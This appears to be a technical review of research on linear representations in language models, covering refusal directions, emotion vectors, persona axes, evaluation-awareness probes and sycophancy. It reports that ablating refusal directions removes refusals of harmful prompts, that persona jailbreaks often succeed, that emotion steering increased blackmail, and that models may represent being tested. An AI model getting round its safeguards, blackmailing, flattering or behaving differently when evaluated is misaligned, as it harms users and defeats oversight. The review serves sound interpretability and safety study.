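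It is unclear why steering worked. The sign of a leading component is arbitrary, so subtracting it could make the model represent a request as either less harmful or more harmful. Either change could produce safe answers, because a model may refuse more often when it represents requests as more harmful. Distinguishing the two explanations would require checking which end of the direction corresponds to harmful text and whether the safe answers were refusals.

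### Cones of effective directions

Wollschläger and colleagues tested uniqueness directly by using gradient descent to search for directions instead of computing them from contrasts. They looked for a direction that should make refusal steadily more likely as more of it is added. Ablating it should stop refusals of harmful prompts without changing responses to harmless ones. The difference of means from the broad contrast was effective but not the best direction available, because ablating it did more damage than ablating the optimised directions. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the difference of means lowered the score on the misconceptions test from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the optimised direction lowered it to 56.7.

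Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for cones, in which every non-negative combination of several orthogonal directions also works. The weights can't be negative because reversing a direction should reverse its effect. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the least effective directions in a cone became weaker as the cone gained dimensions. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, this decline was faster in smaller models. Yu and colleagues later found similar cones for true and false statements.

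Several orthogonal directions with the same effect contradict the claim that the effective direction is unique. They don't contradict the claim that one exists, since each is another example. Nor do they show that the model decides to refuse in several ways. Suppose a model stores two numbers about a request and refuses if their sum is above 1.5. Harmless requests give (0, 0) and harmful ones give (1, 1):

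| Change to the activation | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0), answers | (1, 1), refuses |
| Add 2 to the first number | (2, 0), refuses | (3, 1), refuses |
| Add 2 to the second number | (0, 2), refuses | (1, 3), refuses |
| Set the first number to zero | (0, 0), answers | (0, 1), answers |
| Set the second number to zero | (0, 0), answers | (1, 0), answers |

The two axes are at right angles, and both axes and every direction between them pass the tests for a refusal direction. Together, these directions form a two-dimensional cone. But whether the model refuses still depends on how one sum compares with one threshold, and a probe trained to predict refusal could use the same sum.

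A variance share is a poor way to detect a cone because it depends on which directions are in the set. Five orthogonal directions have a share of 20%. But if we draw many directions at random from the cone they define, as Wollschläger and colleagues did to test it, the expected share for a cone with $N$ dimensions is

$$\frac{1}{N} + \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\frac{2}{\pi}$$

For five dimensions this is 71%, and it stays above 63% however many dimensions the cone has. Non-negative weights make the directions lean towards the middle of the cone, so they share a large component. The 61% for the 11 kinds of refusal is therefore compatible with either one direction plus unrelated differences or a cone of many effective directions.

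Wollschläger and colleagues found that two orthogonal directions can still affect each other. They found a direction orthogonal to the difference of means, ablated each in turn, and measured how strongly the other appeared in the activations. Ablating one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore searched for "representationally independent" directions, where ablating one leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer.

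They found several directions that still affected refusal, though each new one had a weaker effect than those before it. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more together was more effective than ablating the difference of means, but combining differences of means from several layers did not help. They concluded that several mechanisms drive refusal.

The evidence for separate mechanisms is better for independent directions than for the cones, but the example with two numbers could give the same result if separate earlier computations set the two numbers. Neither number would then affect the other, and removing both would lower the sum further than removing one. Independent directions can therefore reflect several ways of recognising a harmful request that all feed into one decision. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained all their directions to produce similar outputs, using example responses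 generated with the original difference of means. This made the directions more likely to have the same effect, and made mechanisms for other kinds of refusal harder to find.

### Harm and self-reference

Khindkar and Povarova compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of requests about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" For each kind, they fitted a linear classifier in Gemma-2-9B-IT to separate it from neutral questions, using 10 prompts of each type. The two classifier directions had a cosine of 0.25, which gives a variance share of 63%. The minimum share for two directions is 50%, and the expected share for two unrelated contrasts with a shared reference is about 75%.

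Khindkar and Povarova worried that using the same neutral questions might have created the separation between the directions. A shared reference normally makes directions more similar, so the separation is more convincing than they suggest. The small sample is a larger concern. In 3,584 dimensions, many classifiers can separate 20 prompts perfectly, and the classifier direction for harmful requests had a cosine of only 0.68 with the difference of means from the same prompts.

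Their interventions provide better evidence. They suppressed autoencoder latents associated with each kind of refusal and measured how often the model still refused:

| Latents suppressed | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of requests about the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Associated with harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| Associated with requests about the model | 95% | 35% |

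Suppressing random latents had no effect. This selectivity would be hard to explain if both kinds of refusal depended on exactly the same features. But the model's behaviour changed less than the fall to 35% suggests, because it mostly replaced formal refusals with vaguer evasions. Compliance with the requests, as scored by a language model, did not clearly increase. The test also used at most 20 prompts of each kind.

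In another experiment, Khindkar and Povarova added the difference of means for harmful requests to the activations for questions about the model. The model still refused, but the frequency of words about harm and safety rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the frequency was between 1.1 and 2.2. When asked for its safety guidelines, the model had originally introduced itself as an AI assistant, but with the direction added it replied that it couldn't provide information that might harm others. Their word list includes stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so some of the increase comes from more formal refusals.

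In the reverse test, adding the self-reference contrast to harmful requests increased phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.2 to 2.8 per 100 tokens. Khindkar and Povarova describe one effect as roughly ten times the other, but their figures give increases of 7.8 and 2.5, a ratio of about three. The word lists also differ, so this ratio doesn't show that one direction is three times as effective.

### A shared core or several mechanisms

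Joad and colleagues interpret refusal as a shared core with parts specific to each category, while Wollschläger and colleagues argue that several mechanisms produce it. Many of the steering results fit both interpretations. If separate mechanisms lead to one decision, steering strongly on any of them will produce refusals at similar rates, as steering on a shared core would.

The geometry provides only weak evidence for a core, since a shared reference could produce most of the 61%. Ablation provides better evidence, because removing a broad safety direction affected some refusals unrelated to safety. But Gemma still made most of these refusals, and Khindkar and Povarova weakened one kind of refusal while leaving another almost intact. Ablation may also understate what a direction normally does. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and others on refusal features that stay inactive until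 researchers suppress earlier ones, so a backup feature could hide the importance of the removed direction.

These results are best explained if models recognise different reasons to refuse in partly separate ways, then use some of the same later computation to produce the refusal. Khindkar and Povarova found some support for this. In a middle layer, suppressing the latents for harmful requests had almost no effect on how the model responded to questions about itself. In a late layer, it made the model more compliant with both harmful requests and questions about itself. Many of the late latents responded to apologies and warnings, which both kinds of refusal can contain. Khindkar and Povarova interpret the differences between layers as evidence for two separate circuits, but a shared late stage would explain the overlap better.

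A stronger test would compare refused and answered requests within each category, which holds the kind of request constant and gives each contrast its own baseline. If a common late stage exists, these contrasts should agree more in late layers than in early ones, and ablating their common direction in the late layers should weaken every kind of refusal. If the contrasts agree but ablation stops only safety refusals, the common direction would accompany the other refusals without causing them.

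## Emotions and personas

For the 11 kinds of refusal, the leading component explained 61% of the variance, though a shared baseline could account for much of that. Research on emotions and personas covers up to several hundred concepts and often measures each one against the average of all of them. In sets this large, a leading component that explains only a quarter of the variance can be strong evidence of a common axis, even though most of the difference between two emotions would typically lie off that axis.

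### Building emotion vectors from stories

In *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew and others (2026) computed vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B. This is a base model, which means that it has learned to predict text but has had no further training as a chat assistant. The procedure has four steps:

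1. Claude writes 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each emotion, without naming the emotion. This gives 205,200 stories.
2. The model under study reads each story, and the researcher averages its activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear.
3. The researcher averages the results over the 1,200 stories for each emotion, then subtracts the average over all 171 emotions.
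4. The model also reads emotionally neutral dialogues. The researcher finds the principal components that explain half the variance in those activations and removes them from every emotion vector.

All the emotions use the same topics, so differences in topic should largely cancel. The third step centres the vectors, so each one represents how an emotion differs from the others on the list rather than from a neutral state. The last step is meant to remove other differences unrelated to emotion, and in Gemma it removed 18% of the variance.

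Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* that steering Claude with its emotion vectors changed its preferences and increased misbehaviour such as blackmail. Hollowell did no steering, so the replication covers only the geometric and decoding claims.

### A quarter of the variance

At layer 31 of Gemma, about two-thirds of the way through the model, the first three components account for 26.7%, 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance. In Claude, the first two accounted for about 27% and 14%. The first component runs from emotions such as "optimistic", "kind" and "cheerful" to "terrified", "hysterical" and "frightened". Psychologists call this dimension valence, or pleasantness.

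After centring, 171 vectors span at most 170 dimensions, so the leading axis's share can't be lower than about 0.6%. For random vectors in Gemma's 4,608 dimensions, it would be about 0.8%, roughly a thirtieth of the observed 26.7%. Real activations vary mostly along a few dimensions, so a more realistic null value for this many vectors would be close to the leading axis's share among activations in general. But the fourth step should have removed the largest of those axes, so this concentration probably doesn't explain the result. Shuffling the emotion labels among stories on the same topic before averaging would test this directly.

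The 26.7% is equally strong evidence that the emotions don't lie on a single line. If they differed only in valence, the share would be close to 100%. Noise can't explain the other 73%, since each average covers 1,200 stories, and Scherbakov and colleagues' story-based vectors were over 90% reliable with about a tenth as many. The three published shares imply a participation ratio between 6.4 and 9.7, so the emotions vary about as much as if they were spread evenly over six to ten dimensions. For example, "outraged" and "depressed" are both unpleasant but lie near opposite ends of the second component.

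A share of variance in centred vectors describes the differences between emotions rather than agreement between contrasts. The 171 vectors add up to zero, so they can't all point the same way, and their mean pairwise cosine is close to zero. As with any set of concepts, a PCA of the emotions gives the same components as an uncentred PCA of all 14,535 pairwise differences between them. If those differences have similar lengths, a share of 26.7% means that a typical difference has a cosine of about 0.52 with the valence axis.

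### Six emotions and seven framings

Studies with fewer vectors report higher shares of variance. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in three models that process text and images. They computed these separately for seven sources, including stories, photographs of faces and synthetic scenes. They also subtracted the average across emotions and removed components found in neutral material. Across models and sources, the first component explained 30–46% of the variance, and the first two together explained 55–75%.

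*Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026) gave the small model Qwen 3.5 0.8B coding tasks that are impossible as specified. After its first attempt, the model received a follow-up message that was either calm or used one of seven other framings: pressure, urgency, approval, shame, curiosity, encouragement or threat. Usman averaged the final token's activation over 20 replies per framing, subtracted the calm average and scaled each difference to unit length. The first principal component of these differences explained 59.5% of the variance.

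All seven differences subtract the same calm baseline. Without centring, that shared baseline alone would give seven unrelated framings a share of about 57%, so it matters whether Usman centred them. The paper's formula uses a centred matrix, but its map of the framings places calm at the origin. That is correct only without centring, because centring moves the origin to the average of the seven differences.

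Another result suggests that the baseline isn't responsible in either case. Usman subtracted the average difference for two positive framings from the average for three negative ones, and the result had a cosine of 0.951 with the first component. This subtraction cancels the calm baseline, so a component produced mainly by the baseline would have little in common with the result. The cosine between curiosity and urgency was also −0.252, whereas a shared baseline alone would make it about 0.5. The 59.5% is therefore probably a centred share, with a floor of 17%.

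It is less clear that the component represents emotion. Usman assigned the positive and negative labels after seeing the results and describes the analysis as exploratory. The activations come from the last token of each reply at the final layer, where they mainly determine what the model would write next, so a framing that changed how replies ended could produce a large difference. The framings also differ in their instructions. The pressure message explicitly allows a shortcut, and such a difference in wording can produce a direction without any change in emotion.

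| Set | First component | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| 171 emotions | 26.7% | 0.6% |
| Six emotions | 30–46% | 20% |
| Seven framings | 59.5% | 17% if centred |

These percentages can't be ranked. Suppose we drew six emotions at random from the 171. On average, the valence axis would still hold about 26.7% of the variance. The other 73.3% would have only five dimensions to occupy, so about a fifth of it would fall along the same line by chance. This gives a share of

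$$0.267 + \frac{0.733}{5} \approx 0.41$$

and the best-fitting line for those six could only do better. The 30–46% for six emotions is therefore no evidence of a stronger common axis than the 27% for 171.

Dividing each share by its floor doesn't solve the problem, because the largest possible ratio is 5 for six centred vectors and 170 for 171 vectors. The share also depends on which concepts are in the set. The 171 concepts include "afraid", "scared" and "frightened" separately, although the vectors for "scared" and "frightened" each have a cosine of at least 0.98 with the vector for "afraid". Adding more words for fear would give fear more influence over the components, even if the model stayed the same.

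### Comparison with human ratings

A component's share of the variance doesn't show what it represents, so Hollowell followed the original study and compared the components with ratings of emotion words that psychologists collected in 1977. The ratings cover 45 of the 171 emotions. Positions on the first component correlated with rated pleasantness at 0.72 for Gemma, compared with 0.81 for Claude. The difference could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for Gemma runs from 0.54 to 0.85. None of 5,000 random shuffles of the ratings produced a correlation as high as 0.72.

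Positions on the second component correlated at 0.67 with ratings of arousal, which is how activated or calm an emotion is. But Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated, because the result depends on which emotions are chosen. In two thirds of random subsets of 27 emotions, arousal moved off the second component, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. This is unsurprising, since components with shares as close as 13.4% and 11.6% are unstable. A combination of the two components correlated at 0.75 with arousal, so the plane they span seems to describe arousal better than either component alone.

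Ratings are much less informative when the set of emotions is small. With only six emotions, an unrelated component would still have an average absolute correlation of about 0.38 with any set of ratings, and a correlation would have to reach about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Xing and colleagues found that agreement with valence was generally stronger and steadier than with arousal. But happiness is the only clearly pleasant emotion of the six, so a component that only separated happiness from the rest would also match valence well.

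Hollowell also tested how much of the structure comes from the words in the stories. He averaged the tokens' initial vectors, which don't depend on context, over the same stories. The first component of these averages had 23.1% of the variance and a correlation of 0.48 with pleasantness. Happy and frightened characters do and notice different things, so their stories use different words even when they never name the emotion. Most of the 27% therefore doesn't require the model to work out what a character feels. The model's layers raise the component's share of the variance only from 23.1% to 27%, but they raise its correlation with pleasantness from 0.48 to 0.72.

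The share and the correlation can even move in opposite directions. These are Hollowell's averages for groups of layers in Gemma:

| Layers | Share of the first component | Correlation with pleasantness |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 29% | 0.47 |
| 12–21 | 35% | 0.48 |
| 22–26 | 29% | 0.69 |
| 27–34 | 27% | 0.74 |
| 35–40 | 27% | 0.74 |
| 41–45 | 32% | 0.65 |

The highest share was 43%, at layer 10, where the first component matched valence much less closely than at layer 31. Choosing the layer with the highest share would therefore have given a worse valence axis.

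### Other stories, layers and models

Van der Ben and colleagues repeated the analysis with two smaller chat models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories per emotion and read both sets. The highest correlation between the first component and human valence ratings was between 0.72 and 0.83 in all four combinations of reader and writer. The second component's correlation with arousal ratings depended on which model wrote the stories. With either model as reader, it never exceeded 0.21 for Apertus's stories but reached 0.41–0.45 for Gemma's.

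The first component matched valence at different depths in the two models. In Apertus, the correlation was close to zero for most of the first half of the network and rose above 0.57 by layer 21. When Gemma read its own stories, the correlation fell from 0.83 at layer 16 to 0.14 at layer 17 and did not recover in later layers. But the emotions stayed arranged in a fairly similar way relative to one another throughout Gemma's layers. The most likely explanation is that Gemma still represented valence after layer 16, but some other difference between the stories had become larger. The first component also failed to capture truth in some of Schouten and Bloem's datasets because other differences were larger.

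Van der Ben and colleagues also compared valence directions between layers. For Apertus reading its own stories, the directions from any two layers had a cosine of at most 0.49 in magnitude. The method may explain part of this variation. Where the first component didn't match the ratings significantly, they used the direction that matched best, and with 171 emotions in thousands of dimensions, many different directions can match perfectly. Even so, a monitor or steering vector taken from one layer may not work at another.

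Emotion directions also differ between text and images. In the models that Xing and colleagues studied, the text and image vectors for the same emotion had cosines of only 0.15–0.31. The relations among the emotions were more stable. The rotation that best matched five text vectors to their corresponding image vectors usually predicted the sixth better than chance. The main exception was one set of face photographs, in which disgust was closer to happiness, and fear to anger, than in the other sources.

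Despite the low cosines, adding an emotion's text vector to the activations for a photograph of a face made the model more likely to name that emotion. The image vector had a similar effect, while random directions of the same size had almost none. In one model, steering with emotion vectors changed the predicted emotion for 47% of photographs and the predicted gender for 2%. Two vectors for the same concept can therefore be far from parallel and still have similar effects that are specific to that concept.

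There is also some evidence that a valence axis derived from stories can detect sentiment in other kinds of text. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote one story for each of nine emotions and had a language model paraphrase each story 50 times. They then averaged Qwen3-4B's activations for each emotion and took the first component of the nine averages. Without further training, this component separated positive from negative film reviews with an AUC of 0.832, compared with 0.837 for a classifier trained on 5,000 labelled examples.

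Radwan and colleagues then extracted axes from 14 models. The average correlation between axes was 0.995 across sizes of Qwen3, but only 0.585 between model families. Activations in models of different widths don't share a coordinate system, so these correlations must compare where each axis places the same material, not the directions themselves.

Emotion scores are harder to interpret for individual tokens than for whole passages. When Hollowell ran Gemma on 47,000 ordinary documents, the passages that scored highest for an emotion usually suited it. But for 53% of the emotions, the highest-scoring token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Even when a top-scoring document contained the emotion's name, that name was the highest-scoring token only 6% of the time.

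### The Assistant Axis

Developers train chat models to behave as a helpful assistant by default, but a model can also play other characters, or personas. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared personas in three open chat models. They wrote five instructions for each of 275 roles, such as "bard", "ghost" and "consultant", and combined each instruction with the same 240 questions. A language model judged whether the chat model fully played the role in each reply or showed some of the role's traits while still identifying itself as an AI.

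The researchers averaged the middle-layer activations separately for the two kinds of reply, so one role could contribute two vectors. They then subtracted the average vector and ran PCA. The last column below shows how many components would be needed if the variance were spread evenly.

| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% of the variance | If spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 313 |
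| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 324 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 264 |

The roles are concentrated in a small part of the activation space, but they don't lie on one line. The counts alone show only that the first component explains at least 17.5% of the variance in Gemma and at least 3.7% in Llama.

The first component's meaning varied much less across models than the number of components did. Roles such as "evaluator", "reviewer" and "consultant" were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other. The roles' positions along this component had correlations above 0.92 between every pair of models. For the second component, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between either of them and Gemma.

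Lu and colleagues interpreted the first component by locating each model's default persona on it. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default persona was 0.03 from one end of the first component, but 0.27–0.50 from the nearer end on the next nine. They conclude that the first component measures how similar a persona is to the default assistant.

The design may have made this component more prominent. At least 102 roles in Llama and 188 in Qwen contributed two vectors, one for fully playing the role and one for playing it while still identifying as an AI, so the set includes a contrast between dropping and keeping the assistant's identity. But this contrast can't easily explain why evaluators and bards are at opposite ends. Lu and colleagues also found a similar first component when they replaced the roles with 240 character traits, ranging from traits such as "conscientious"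 and "calm" at one end to "flippant" and "bitter" at the other.

They mainly steered with a difference of means instead of the first component. They subtracted the average activation for fully played roles from the average for the default persona and called the result the Assistant Axis. Its cosine with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model, so up to half of its squared length could be orthogonal to that component. Steering along the first component worked about as well, but they recommend the difference of means because the first component might not represent the assistant in another model.

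When told to act as an economist, unsteered Qwen still described itself as a language model. When steered away from the assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering in this direction made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, poetic style. Steering towards the assistant made the models less likely to comply with harmful requests that used a persona to get around their training. Without steering, these requests succeeded 65–89% of the time.

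The researchers also used a gentler intervention, called activation capping, which changes an activation only when it drifts too far from the assistant. With $v$ as the axis, scaled to length one, and $\tau$ as a threshold, it replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h - v\,\min(h^\top v - \tau,\ 0)$$

Capping raises the projection $h^\top v$ to $\tau$ if it is below $\tau$ and otherwise leaves the activation unchanged. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks. Lu and colleagues appear to have chosen the layers and threshold using the same tests, so the reduction might be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

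Part of the axis seems to predate assistant training. When the base version of Gemma processed the same replies, its first component had a cosine of 0.93 with the chat model's. Base models have no default assistant, but steering them along the axis made them more likely to describe themselves as therapists or consultants and less likely to mention a religious purpose. In a base model, "helpful and professional" might therefore describe the direction better than "the Assistant".

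Position on the axis also predicts only part of a model's behaviour. Lu and colleagues asked models to play a role in one reply, then made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39–0.52. But the model complied more often as a "demon" than as an "angel", though both roles were about equally far from the assistant, so the difference between them must lie largely in the other components.

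## Self-monitoring states and the signal of a changed prompt

Human ratings helped to show that the leading component of the emotion vectors reflects pleasantness. Such evidence is needed because a component can account for nearly all the variance and still have little to do with the concepts under study. This can happen when the contrasts share a nuisance signal, a difference between the two sets of prompts other than the intended one. The clearest example comes from prompts meant to change how a model represents its own situation, such as whether someone is testing it.

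### Six states and one large component

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, studied six of these states. For each state, they took 200 questions and put one of two framings before each question:

| State | Positive framing | Negative framing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | The answer will be scored | A friend is asking casually |
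| Self-assessed capability | The model is an expert | The model often makes mistakes |
| Perceived risk | Errors have consequences | It's only practice |
| Computational effort | Give only the final answer | Take time and show the reasoning |
| Audience expertise | Explain to a researcher | Explain to a five-year-old |
| Intentionality | Be precise and factual | Explore creatively |

They averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt, subtracted the negative average from the positive one, and ran a principal component analysis on the six differences. They also trained a logistic regression probe for each state at every layer and compared the weights of the most accurate probes.

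| Model | First component | Second component | Largest cosine between probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 91.6% | 7.6% | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.9% | 2.3% | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-30B | 72.0% | not given | 0.04 (three states only) |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.1% | 2.8% | 0.15 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 68.0% | 31.6% | 0.16 |

The first component's lowest possible share for six contrasts is 17%, or 20% if they are centred. A shared reference can't explain the difference, because each state has its own negative framing. Li and colleagues instead attribute the first component to a signal that the prompt has been modified. They argue that the probes find six separate states besides this signal, because the probes' directions are nearly orthogonal.

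Suppose, for example, that each contrast is the sum of a common part of length 3 and a specific part of length 1, and that all these parts are at right angles to each other. Any two contrasts then have an inner product of 9 and squared lengths of 10, so their cosine is 0.9. Six such contrasts have a variance share of 92%, even though their specific parts are unrelated. The variance share would be the same whether the common part was a nuisance signal or a real state present in all six, so we can't use it to distinguish the two.

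### Was the signal a modified prompt?

One problem with this explanation is that both prompts in every pair are modified. If adding any framing to a question had the same effect on the activations, subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's would cancel that effect. The remaining component must therefore reflect a difference between the positive and negative framings. That difference may be tone, since most of the positive framings are strict or formal and most of the negative ones are relaxed. The component would then be a nuisance signal in research on evaluation awareness, though it would be a valid concept to study in research on formality.

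The high shares might not require a common part, because the analysis used raw differences. Six orthogonal contrasts would give a share of 97% if one were about 12 times as long as each of the others. Two long orthogonal contrasts and four very short ones would give the figures for Llama-4. Scaling the contrasts to unit length would test whether differences in length explain the high shares.

The six contrasts may have been centred, since the sixth component has 0.0% of the variance in all four models with complete results. Centring six vectors always produces a zero there, although rounding could also explain it. If they were centred, that removed any signal of equal strength in all six, so the first component must be something that varied between states.

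Control prompts could identify the component more directly. A researcher could compare a bare question with the same question after an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the weather. If the component signals that the prompt has changed, this contrast should lie along it, and both framings should move the activations in the same direction relative to the bare question. The researcher could also compare formal and casual versions of the irrelevant sentence. If this tone contrast lies along the component but the first contrast doesn't, tone is the better explanation. Comparing two irrelevant sentences of the same length and tone would show how far the activations move along the component when only the wording changes.

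Experiments on evaluation awareness give some reason to expect a nuisance signal. Benchmark questions usually look different from ordinary requests, so a probe that separates them may detect their format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) used a two-by-two set of prompts and rewrites to partly separate format from context. Probes trained in the usual way mostly tracked benchmark format, and they failed on prompts moved into a different format. Models may still represent being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites work by Devbunova in which a paired training design, with format and context uncorrelated, recovered a signal for the context.

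### Why orthogonal probes are weak evidence

A probe for evaluation awareness learns to ignore whatever the positive and negative prompts share, such as the maths question. But training doesn't push it to ignore a signal that all six contrasts share, because that signal also separates the probe's two classes. Its training data doesn't include the prompts for the other five states, so the probe can't learn which part of the difference is specific to evaluation.

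The probes can still come out orthogonal, because a probe also gives little weight to directions in which activations vary widely within each class. If both classes have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and $\delta$ is the difference between their means, the weights that best separate them (for normally distributed activations) are proportional to

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

Logistic regression often gives similar weights. In the earlier example, suppose the standard deviation within each class is 3 along the common part and 0.5 along each specific part. Dividing each part of the contrast by its variance gives a weight of 3/9 = 0.33 on the common part and 1/0.25 = 4 on the specific part. Two probes then have a cosine of 0.007, compared with 0.9 for the contrasts they come from. If the standard deviation were the same in every direction, the probes would also have a cosine of 0.9.

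The low cosines are therefore compatible with a large common part. They don't show that the remaining parts are six distinct states, because low cosines have at least two other possible causes.

The probes come from different layers. In Qwen3-14B, the best layer was 4 for effort, 6 for risk and 18 for audience expertise. Van der Ben and colleagues found that even valence directions for one set of stories had low cosines between layers, so a single state might look like two orthogonal states if it were probed at layers 4 and 18.

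The other is noise, because with only 400 prompts per state, a probe's weights may depend heavily on which prompts it was trained on. In an extreme case, Llama-4's probe for audience expertise was right only 43% of the time, worse than guessing, and its cosine with each of the other five probes rounded to 0.00. A probe that has learned nothing will usually be nearly orthogonal to the others. To interpret a cosine of 0.15 between states, we would need to know the probes' split-half reliability.

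A difference of means and a probe can also give different cosines when both classify equally well. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* examined three kinds of wrong medical answer in Llama-3.1-8B: factual errors, broken reasoning, and errors on questions that the model usually gets right. The differences of means had an average cosine of 0.82. All three used correct answers as the baseline, which would have raised that figure. The cosines between probe weights were 0.23–0.54. Both methods identified the kind of error about 51% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

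The claim that contrasts are parallel is only about the differences of means. The best test of whether two states can be read separately is to apply the probe for one to prompts for the other. If a probe for evaluation awareness also separated high-risk from low-risk prompts, it would not be specific to evaluation, even if its cosine with the risk probe were zero.

### What transfer and steering add

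Li and colleagues offer two further arguments that the probes detect real states. First, they applied the probes to trivia questions from a different benchmark. Accuracy averaged 94% for Qwen3-14B, but between 54% and 80% for the other four models. The questions were new but the framing templates were the same, so a probe that detected only the wording about a friend asking casually would also pass these tests.

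The tests also seem to have been small. The layer-by-layer accuracies for Qwen3-235B and Llama-4 are all multiples of one seventh, which fits a test set of seven prompts better than the 80 that the stated design implies. On the trivia questions, both models' accuracies are all multiples of one quarter. The perfect scores reported for the largest model are therefore less impressive than they look.

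Second, they steered the models with the probe directions. The clearest effect was in Qwen3-30B, where steering towards low effort shortened replies by 28%. Qwen3-14B solved 44% of 16 maths problems when steered towards high capability, 38% when unsteered and 25% when steered the other way, so steering towards high capability gained one problem over the unsteered model. When they added all six directions at once, 16 of the 30 scores (six states in five models) rose as predicted, about as many as expected by chance. All these interventions used probe directions, so they don't show what the first component of the contrasts does.

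### Word length

Nuisance signals can also hide a common direction. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) examined differences between the representations of paired words in Gemma-2-2b, a small open model. In its first layer, the leading component of these differences mainly tracked the difference in length between the two words' last tokens. In one of their examples, the contrasts from Austria to Vienna and from Switzerland to Bern should be parallel if the model has a direction for capitals. But "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words, which pulls the second contrast away from the first.

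Suppose every country-to-capital contrast has the same relation component, of length 1, and a perpendicular component equal to 0.3 times the difference between the capital's letter count and the country's. "Vienna" has one letter fewer than "Austria", and "Bern" has seven fewer than "Switzerland", so their contrasts have a cosine of 0.67. "Beijing" has two more letters than "China", and this difference in word length makes the cosine between China's contrast and Switzerland's slightly negative, at −0.10, even though their relation components are identical. With plurals, the same signal would usually increase agreement, because most English plurals are one or two letters longer than their singulars.

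The researchers removed such signals with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which uses the labels of the relations. It looks for directions $w$ with large values of

$$\frac{w^\top S_B\, w}{w^\top S_W\, w}$$

Here $S_B$ is the covariance of the average contrasts for different relations, and $S_W$ is the covariance of the contrasts within a relation. Word length varies widely among pairs of countries and capitals, so it makes the denominator large and LDA gives it little weight. After this projection, contrasts for the same relation clustered much more tightly, and the quadrilaterals formed by pairs of related words came closer to parallelograms and trapezoids.

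Some of this improvement is automatic, because LDA selects directions in which the labelled contrasts agree. With more dimensions than examples, it can make the clusters almost arbitrarily tight, so a convincing test needs word pairs that weren't used to choose the projection. LDA also discards any component common to every contrast, whether it represents word length, tone or a concept, because such a component doesn't differ between relations and so adds nothing to the numerator. LDA therefore can't be used to test whether a common component is real. With only two classes, LDA gives the weights $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ from the probe example. This is why the same kind of method can both make contrasts within a word relation agree more closely and make contrasts with a large common part look orthogonal.

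### Three kinds of sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, treat a large common part as a real state that different kinds of sycophancy share. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 situations with social pressure to agree, such as a manager asking an employee to approve a misleading report. Each situation came with one of three sycophantic personas, who agree out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. They subtracted the model's activation under a balanced, honest persona from its activation under the sycophantic persona in the same situation.

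At layer 18, the average contrast for warmth had a cosine of 0.87 with the one for conflict avoidance and 0.75 with the one for approval seeking. Conflict avoidance and approval seeking had a cosine of 0.63 with each other. Given these cosines, a single shared direction accounts for 83% of the variance across the three average contrasts. Jain and colleagues describe this direction as an axis for entering a sycophantic mode, and estimate that it accounts for about 40% of the variance when they analyse situations individually.

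The 83% is less impressive than it looks, since three unrelated personas compared with the same baseline would have a share of about 67%. The prompts also differ in length, with about 80 to 95 words of instructions for each sycophantic persona and 30 for the honest one. The common direction could partly represent a longer or more forceful description. One attention head behaved almost identically for all three sycophantic personas, attending more to the persona's description than it did for the baseline. Jain and colleagues suggest that this head helps the model adopt a persona, but a description three times as long may attract more attention simply because it has more tokens.

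The sycophancy reading has more behavioural support than the metacognition study has for its common component. On a scale from 0 to 1, a language model rated the replies of the three personas at 0.87–0.94 for sycophancy, compared with 0.35 for the baseline. The personas therefore shared a behaviour that the common direction might represent. A fifth persona, instructed to put accuracy above social comfort, scored 0.05. Its description is also much longer than the baseline's, so it would make a good control, but the recorded activations cover only the other four. If its contrast with the baseline pointed along the common direction, that direction would probably represent the presence of a detailed persona, whereas sycophancy would be more likely if the contrast pointed the opposite way.

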